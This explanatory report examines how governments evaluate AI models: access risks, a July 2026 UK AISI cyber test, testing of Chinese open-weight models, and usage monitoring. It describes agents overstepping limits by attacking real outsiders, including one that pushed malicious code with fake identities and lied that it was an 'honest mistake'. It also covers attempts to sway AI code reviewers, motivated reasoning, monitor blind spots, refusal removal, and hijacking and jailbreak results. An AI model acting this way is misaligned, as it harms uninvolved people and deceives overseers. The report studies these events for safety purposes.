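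Hurel and colleagues rated how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of risk. They drew on research, reported incidents and consultations with 39 experts. A rating of "high" means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. The table shows some of their ratings, with a dash where they gave none.

| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
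|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries and reading answers | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Low | Medium | High |

Every kind of access carries some risk, since even someone who can only send queries could use the answers to train an imitation of the model. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change the model's internals the most dangerous kind overall, because an attacker could add a backdoor or remove safety training, and the change would affect everyone who later used that copy. An agency could avoid much of this danger by retraining a separate copy that never goes back into the product.

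Hurel and colleagues present their ratings as a rough guide, and Google supported the project. They also left government regulators out of their scope, so the ratings may not fully apply to a public agency. The category for reading a model's internals is very broad, covering both seeing a few activations and holding the weights. A thief would need the weights to get an exact copy of the model, but an evaluator can run a probe without holding them.

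Providing access also takes up staff time. A company's employees have to set up secure systems, prepare special versions of the model and answer questions, often while working on the next release. OpenAI had to do custom engineering for AISI. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate everything from the beginning.

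### Protections and their limits

Developers can protect the weights by keeping them on their own servers and giving evaluators an interface that returns activations or runs approved retraining. This is probably the most practical option for many tests. But the evaluator then has to trust that the results come from the right model, a problem similar to the swapped responses that Goyal and colleagues studied.

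A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that can, in principle, run an evaluator's test on a company's model without showing the test questions to the company or the model's weights to the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues say such privacy tools must become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale. Enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

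Evaluators can instead work at the company's offices, where staff can screen them, escort them and let them read documents in a closed room. This makes it harder to take secrets out, but it limits how many people can take part and for how long. Working on site also doesn't guarantee deep access. Goyal and colleagues note that after the Hugging Face break-in, three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model involved.

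Companies can log everything an evaluator does, which helps catch theft and misuse but also shows them the evaluator's private test questions. Confidentiality agreements protect trade secrets but can also keep unwelcome results from the public. Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

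Hurel and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, which are among the simplest protections, because a forgotten account can give an attacker a way in long after the evaluation has ended. But if the account expires on launch day, the evaluator loses its special access just as the product is released. An agency that wants to keep testing could agree in advance on new credentials for each round that expire when the round ends.

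## The British cyber test of July 2026

In the last week of July 2026, AISI tested AI agents on two simulated networks, one it already used and a new one it wanted to compare with the first. Each agent had to break in and find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent went beyond the simulated networks and took action against real people and organisations.

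### The set-up and the models

AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but nobody told the agents to leave the public internet alone. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's follow-up study, reprints the standing instructions, which described a hacking competition and told the model not to give up if its first approach failed.

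The agents had internet access by design, so they didn't have to escape from anything to get online. By contrast, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had put the company's models online in the incidents it disclosed on 30 July.

People outside the developers were already using both models that misbehaved. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only through Project Glasswing, its invitation-only programme for defensive security work, which had grown to roughly 200 organisations in June. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Mythos 5 lacks the classifiers that Anthropic builds into Fable 5, the sibling model it sells to the public.

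AISI stressed that neither model was commercially available in the configuration it tested. This is clearly true of Sol, whose classifiers are on for ordinary users. For Mythos 5, the tested and available configurations may have differed less, because Anthropic's partners apparently also had a version without Fable 5's classifiers.

### How many runs went wrong

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by Sol. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of them in one long chain of activity, so the number of affected runs is a better measure than the number of actions. Sol's two actions came from one run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine affected runs for Mythos 5.

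| Model | Runs | Runs affected | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The gap between Mythos 5 and Sol is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.02). The other five models had no incidents, but this is limited evidence that they behave better, because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would still get through nine runs without an incident about 12% of the time.

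These calculations assume that the runs were independent, but some weren't. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. If one run made misconduct in the next more likely, the true uncertainty is greater than the table shows.

### The most serious case

In the worst run, the agent first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then guessed that the target network used software from GitHub, a public code-sharing platform, and looked for projects that might be connected to the network. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the agent chose a project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It submitted a change containing malicious code and used fake identities to press the maintainer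 to approve it.

An outside developer examined the change and warned that it was malicious. The agent called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to add the malicious code again. It kept going until it ran out of tokens. The maintainer never approved the change, and AISI found no evidence of harm, though it acknowledged that some of the 19 actions had a limited effect in the real world.

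In its technical report, as quoted by Scientific American, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being instructed to. The agent adopted this approach while attempting a hacking task that AISI had set.

### AISI's account of the causes

AISI thinks the agents acted as they did to finish the task. The task was hard, and AISI had mistakenly made it harder. In some runs, the prompt barred the agent from using the network it needed for the intended solution, so it had no permitted way to succeed. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules.

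The faulty prompts can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in 7 of 10 runs with the faulty wording. These runs are separate from the ten in which agents acted against outsiders. The forbidden network was part of the exercise, so nobody outside was at risk, but the model still ignored a written limit that kept it from reaching the answer.

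AISI also blamed its own choices. It had judged open internet access a reasonable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It had assumed that a model with alignment training would not need a warning against deceiving strangers.

The institute asked readers to treat the incident with caution because it had seen a small number of events under unusual conditions and could not say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere. In August, it was also unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. The agent had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

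### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi and colleagues investigated that last uncertainty and published their results in October. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access wrote all the replies the model received, so the replays could not affect anyone.

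In every version, the researchers replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications. Some removed or corrected details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs of a staged exercise. Others stated outright that the maintainer was not an authorised target and that the attack would affect real people.

In separate runs, the researchers stopped and asked the model about the situation. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But the clarifications made no difference when it resumed the task. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, which implies a true rate of at least 89% with 95% confidence. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so this rate doesn't measure how often the model would have submitted malicious code.

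They then added a section to the summary telling the model that the accounts were real, that it must not attack them and that it must undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% interval of 3% to 31%). Giving the model facts about the target had made almost no difference, but the direct order stopped most of the attacks. The three exceptions would still alarm an operator. The order was in the agent's own notes, and Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such limits usually appear in the system prompt or the user's message, where a model might follow them more reliably.

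The replays begin in the middle of an attack, with a plan and half-finished work already in the notes, so they measure whether a model will stop an attack rather than whether it will start one. The difference seems to matter because, according to XenoSpectrum's account of the two October investigations, recognising the harm early made attacks less likely, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

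### Reasons that pointed one way

Mythos 5 often justified its attack by saying that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument for this that they judged clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, the model cited a project file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In 17%, it argued that a real competition would never authorise an attack on a stranger, so the stranger must be part of the competition. That argument assumes the attack was authorised, which was the point in dispute.

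All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that let the model continue. Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the attack went on, although most of the new information it received suggested the maintainer was real. An AI model reviewed the 25 replays with all the clarifications. It found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18, no evidence in six and evidence for a link in one.

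Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it complete tasks. They had no access to information about that training, so this remains a hypothesis. They also relied heavily on what the models wrote about themselves, which may not reflect what drove the models' behaviour. Still, the direction of the errors is hard to explain as mere confusion, because confusion should sometimes have led Mythos 5 to mistake a simulated person for a real one.

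### The comparison with other models

The researchers also replayed the attack with other models. Of the seven in the main comparison, only Opus 5.5 did not attack. The other six, which included GPT-5.5, Sol and the newer Mythos 5.1, often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear for just three: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

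A larger experiment tested whether models would start such an attack themselves. An AI model simulated 100 different hacking challenges, each beginning with notes on many failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
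|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

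Mythos 5's result is far too high to be due to chance. Even if the five runs of each challenge provided no more information than one, the margin of error would be about ten points. The zeros are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same attitude might go ahead. Opus 4.8's rate is probably too low, because three-quarters of its runs ended early when it reached the limit on how much text it could handle.

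According to its safety report for Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour before release as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In AISI's challenges, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8 did. Both results can be correct because Anthropic's assessment covered many other kinds of behaviour, but anyone who relied on the general rating would have missed this large difference.

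AISI used the same challenges on GPT-6 Astra shortly before its release in September. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported more attacks by Astra than by the two older OpenAI models. AISI had no chance to do this with Mythos 5.1 before its release, but by October it was testing that model with the classifiers off and its full reasoning visible, so testing after release had made up for at least part of the missed pre-release testing.

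### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic published its analysis on the same day as AISI. The two teams had shared findings, and a few researchers on each side had worked from the full records. Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It also examined the eight other affected runs. XenoSpectrum reported that in six of them the model had repeatedly guessed at the password of an evaluation computer, and in five it had tried to influence AI tools that it expected to review its code.

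Both organisations found that Anthropic's newer models behaved much better. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, but AISI can't rule out that the models behaved better because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while its successors raised it much more often.

Unlike AISI, Anthropic knows what changed in the training, but it also has an obvious interest in the favourable explanation. Both explanations may be partly true, and the published results can't separate them. AISI is sharing its records with METR for an independent review, which could help clarify the July incident, but only tests that the newer models don't recognise as tests could show that they have improved.

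### Artefact or disposition

The unusual test conditions alone don't explain the attacks. AISI told a hacking agent not to give up, gave it internet access, removed its filters and sometimes made the task impossible. But different models under the same conditions behaved differently, with attack rates in the simulated challenges ranging from 0% to 60%. Clearing up Mythos 5's supposed confusion about who was real also didn't stop its attacks.

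Models also mistake real situations for simulated ones outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure from its internal use of a model, which suggested that it was in a simulation in 0.76% of cases, or about one in 130. A model that can wrongly conclude that a real person is a fictional character could make the same mistake during real work.

The opposite reading is that Mythos 5 has a lasting disposition to attack outsiders, which safeguards and restricted access merely hide. The replays and the 100 challenges support the claim of such a disposition, but only for long, difficult hacking tasks, because the researchers tested nothing else. Multiplying the 60% by the number of tasks people give the model would therefore be meaningless.

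"Merely hide" also understates what the safeguards do. A classifier that blocks a harmful action prevents the harm, even if the model would have gone through with it. These experiments can't show how many of the attacks the classifiers would have blocked, because AISI had them off in July and again in the follow-up. Running the same challenges with the classifiers on would measure that directly.

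Restricted access keeps Mythos 5 away from most criminals, but the organisations in Project Glasswing are the ones likely to give it long hacking tasks, apparently without Fable 5's classifiers. Their use may resemble AISI's test more closely than an ordinary chatbot user's would. They can reduce the risk by stating clearly whom the model must not attack, which stopped most of the attacks in the replays. AISI said it had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

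The most plausible reading is therefore narrower than either of these. Mythos 5 strongly tends to finish difficult hacking tasks and to find reasons to ignore limits that stand in its way. Several other models share this tendency to some degree, and the conditions in July gave Mythos 5 unusual freedom.

### Containing and watching the tests

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but AISI had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked, and for three days the main protection was the caution of strangers on GitHub. AISI acknowledged that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

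AISI now requires a positive reason for giving an agent internet access, and it is adding finer controls over what agents can reach, which it already used in its other tests. According to Anthropic, open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber testing. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test, and it checks that each task has a permitted solution. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

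Monitors that depend on a model's explanations may not be enough. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a similar incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate. A monitor that compares each connection with a list of approved destinations would not have this weakness. The shared accounts in July also show that evaluators need to isolate runs from one another, both for safety and so they can count the results as separate observations.

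Old tests may contain similar incidents that nobody noticed. By the time of iTnews' report, AISI had scanned around 40,000 records of past evaluations, containing almost four million messages. It had notified GitHub and others it could identify as affected, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents left behind. A laboratory that plans such tests could arrange these contacts in advance.

AISI simulated everything in its follow-up experiments, including the internet, so that they could not harm outsiders. This also made it easier for models to recognise the test. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so the researchers left the model out of their main replay results. They are now working on more realistic simulations.

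## Testing models whose weights are public

AISI could run Mythos 5 and Sol without their classifiers only because Anthropic and OpenAI cooperated. Governments usually don't have that cooperation from the developers of Chinese open-weight models, but they can test these models without it once the weights are public.

### Meeting the model after release

Chinese companies are not obliged to give CAISI the early access that American developers agree to, so CAISI usually can't test a Chinese model until after its launch. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July.

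Some developers sell access to a model on their own servers before they publish the weights. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 this way on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. The British and American agencies tested it between those dates, but they could run only a small selection of hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

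In August, Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay (ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*). If a test had gone badly in those two weeks, the weights could still have stayed private, but only if Z.ai had chosen to withhold them.

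### What a private copy allows

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. The model has about 700 billion weights, which take up about 700 gigabytes at one byte each. That fills the memory of five H200 chips, the kind CAISI used, and running the model takes additional memory. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would need about 20 of these chips for its weights alone at the same precision. Hardware on this scale is expensive for a university, but a government can afford it.

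An agency with its own copy of a model's weights has white-box access without needing anyone's permission. The developer can't ban the agency's account, limit its requests or see its questions. The agency can study the model's internals, as AISI's Model Transparency team does with open-weight models. It can also remove the model's refusals, for example through "abliteration", in which testers find the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and edit the weights to suppress it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing.

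The agency can also retrain the model for a dangerous task, to find out how capable a determined group could make it. Further training can improve a model substantially. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the gains to further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4%, more than double GLM-5.2's, on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack (ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals*). Japan's AI Safety Institute also found in its own test that the ability to develop attack code had more than doubled, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported.

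Z.ai had far more money and data than most criminals, so what it added in two months is closer to an upper limit on what criminals could add in that time. Still, a test of GLM-5.2 as downloaded in June could not have shown what the same base model could do by August.

In its published work on GLM-5.2, CAISI didn't retrain the model and tested it only with its trained refusals in place. AISI says that it didn't tune its set-up to get the most out of the open-weight models it tested, and that it probably underestimated them slightly. Both agencies' results are therefore better read as minimum estimates of what the models can do.

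A downloaded model also stays the same, so an agency can repeat a test years later. The joint Kimi K3 assessment gave GLM-5.2 24% on ExploitBench, whereas CAISI's own earlier report gave it 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. If both teams used the same weights, the gap must come from chance or from how they ran the test. With a closed model, a change by the developer could also explain it.

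### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.3

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

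The differences in security were larger. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's hidden instructions than agents running on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

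CAISI also counted how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading claims that match the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The DeepSeek models did so four times as often as the American ones. In a later test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, published in December 2025, CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. A tester who asked only in English would have missed most of this agreement. CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't include a political test of this kind.

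In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a method from school testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and chooses the values that best fit all the results, assuming that

P(model solves task) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

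CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI gets the eight-month lag by finding an older American model with a similar ability, in this case GPT-5.

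A single figure for ability hides large differences between subjects. The table shows some of the scores from CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, in per cent.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
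| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |

The models score nearly the same on science questions and school mathematics, where most are close to the maximum, but the Chinese models are far behind on long practical tasks.

GLM-5.2 did better on security than the older DeepSeek models. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, though an automated system that tailored attacks to each model hijacked it sooner than it hijacked the closed American models. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American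 models did.

Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench and never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In The Last Ones, the simulated company network that AISI also used to test Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. As TechInformed points out, the later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 is less than half the work.

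In an assessment published on 17 September 2026, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. The assessment was still the latest model evaluation on NIST's list in early December. ABC News reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, although NIST's list now includes newer guidance documents. Meanwhile, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) describes as the world's largest open model.

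Other organisations can fill some of the gap because they can download the same weights. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model, and that it repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). Anthropic's researchers used simple techniques to get around the model's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic sells a competing product, but anyone with the weights can check this result.

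### Objections to the method and framing

CAISI has duties both to assess rival countries' AI and to promote American AI. Its first DeepSeek report came with a political message from Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, which adds to the concern about its independence.

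CAISI's published results are more mixed than its message about Chinese models. In 2025, it found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In 2026, it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that GLM-5.2 did well in tests of resistance to hijacking. CAISI would have had little reason to publish the last two findings if it only wanted to discredit Chinese models.

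The choice of benchmarks is harder to judge from outside. DeepSeek's own figures, unlike CAISI's, put V4 Pro about level with American models that were two months old, a difference that The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* also noted. To pre-empt suspicion of cherry-picking, CAISI stated that it had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. Some of them, such as PortBench, are private, which guards against memorised answers but prevents outsiders, including DeepSeek, from checking the tasks. The Kimi K3 assessment also averages the scores of the leading American models without naming them, so readers can't tell which models Kimi K3 was compared with. Their average on ExploitBench was 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

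Fixed token budgets may also understate the capabilities of models that use many tokens per step. This matters for Kimi K3, which AISI and CAISI stopped at 100 million tokens in The Last Ones.

Outside tests sometimes disagree with CAISI's. The firms Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI found the model significantly weaker. Both findings can be right, because CAISI's tests included ExploitBench, which gives the model a flaw and measures what the model can build from it, a different skill from finding one.

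In its safeguard tests, CAISI compared the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own with American products that had their classifiers on. This is fair for a company choosing between a downloaded model and a commercial service, but it doesn't show which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably. The political test has a narrower problem, because it measures agreement with only one government's talking points and can't show whether a model, Chinese or American, repeats another government's.

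### What the weights don't show

An evaluator can't read a model's training data out of its weights. NVIDIA's page for Kimi K2 Thinking, *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*, lists the method of collecting its training data as "Undisclosed". This lack of information matters in the dispute over whether Chinese developers trained their models on the outputs of American ones. Graphistry's researchers suspected that GLM-5.2 was trained this way, and its developer, Z.ai, did not respond to Axios's request for comment. Similar behaviour in two models is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove where the training data came from.

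Testers also cannot tell from the weights who uses a model. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* reported that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to July 2026, but downloads don't measure use, since one download may serve a million people or none. The House committee found that much of the use in American companies is hard to trace, because developers adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products.

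In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial firms. The House committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. CAISI could have measured that model's hacking ability in advance, but only an investigation of the break-ins could connect the model to them.

The developer's own service may also behave differently from the download. CAISI didn't test Z.ai's or DeepSeek's service and warns that results there could differ, especially on security and safeguards. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai said it had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights, so a test of the download would miss the screening and monitoring. A test can also pick up safeguards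 that aren't in the weights. Anzen Research, which audited Kimi K3, warns that some of its refusal figures reflect the hosting provider's filters as well as the model.

### Acting on a finding without a recall

When AISI finds a jailbreak in a closed model, the developer can fix it for every user. Z.ai can release a safer GLM-5.4, but it can't change or delete the copies of GLM-5.3 that people already have. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible. Running a copy is also cheap. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

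The finding is mostly useful to people who defend against the model or are thinking of buying it. A company that learns that an open model can attack small, weakly defended networks has a reason to secure its own before someone attacks them. A buyer who learns that agents running on a model are easy to hijack can keep it away from email and passwords, or choose another model. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI during procurement. A proposal published in Just Security would go further and turn such tests into standards for trustworthy models, though NIST can't make its guidelines binding. According to the article, no Chinese model would come close to passing. That claim is too sweeping, at least for one of the proposed tests, because GLM-5.2 resisted the public hijacking attacks.

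If open models reliably catch up with closed ones some months later, defenders can also use tests of today's best closed model to forecast what freely downloadable models will soon be able to do.

### How far behind the open models are

The estimates vary with the model and the task.

| Who made the estimate | Open-weight model | What they measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | 8 |
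| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so closed models' lead in hacking seems to have shrunk. AISI warned in July that this didn't predict how soon an open model would match Mythos Preview, which had made an unusually large jump in April. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's researchers judged that the model could also build complete attacks on its own. But *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 further behind on an index that combines several hacking tests.

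A reasonable current estimate of the gap is about four to seven months for hacking and perhaps six to eight for general ability. The second range is less certain because it rests on CAISI's tests of two models from the first half of 2026. The gap could also widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports a forecast of up to nine months as the US tightens controls on chips and on copying from American models. Testing Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a good way to check that forecast, and any government with enough chips can now run the model.

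## What usage records and incident files show

A government can learn what a model is capable of by running it, but not how other people use it. Companies, employers and public services hold the records that show this, and most of this evidence never reaches a testing agency.

### Three kinds of information

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, divide this evidence into three kinds.

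| Kind of information | Examples | Who usually holds it | What a government can usually see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration: how companies build models into products | Which industries use a model, and how much | The company whose servers run the model | Business surveys |
| Application use: what happens inside a product | What people ask for, which tools the model uses | The company that runs the product | Companies' reports, conversations that users donate |
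| Incidents and impacts: what happens as a result | Accidents, near misses, misuse, lost jobs | Victims, employers and public services; developers, for the misuse they detect | News reports, public incident databases, official statistics |

One company can hold more than one kind of record. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT, provides them as a service and runs the app, so it has both integration and application records. Duolingo Max, a language-learning product, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, but Duolingo deals with the learners. Similarly, Microsoft offers Mistral's model Mistral Large on its own servers. An agency that sends all its questions to the developer may therefore miss records that another company holds.

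The records are most useful in combination. Suppose an agency receives incident files with 40 complaints about dangerous medical advice from a chatbot. If the company's logs record a million medical conversations in that period, that is one complaint per 25,000 conversations. If they record 40,000, it is one per 1,000, which is far more worrying. Integration records can also reveal a risk that no single customer would notice. If hundreds of employers screen job applications with the same model, a bias in that model could shut the same people out of jobs at all of them.

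Stein and colleagues wrote in October 2024 that governments had little visibility into how different industries use AI. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about their AI use, but a survey can't show what happens in individual conversations. Regulators sometimes get much more information, as Ofcom did from X, but usually after opening a case. AISI's and CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers have centred on testing models. Stein and colleagues suggested extending such agreements to cover post-release data.

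### Summarising conversations without exposing people

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so handing the logs to a government would be a serious intrusion. Some users agree to donate their conversations, but people who know that researchers will read what they type are not a typical group. Another option is for the developer to have software read the conversations and show analysts only a summary. Anthropic described a system of this kind, Clio, in 2024. The method works roughly as follows:

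1. The developer takes a random sample of conversations and removes account details.
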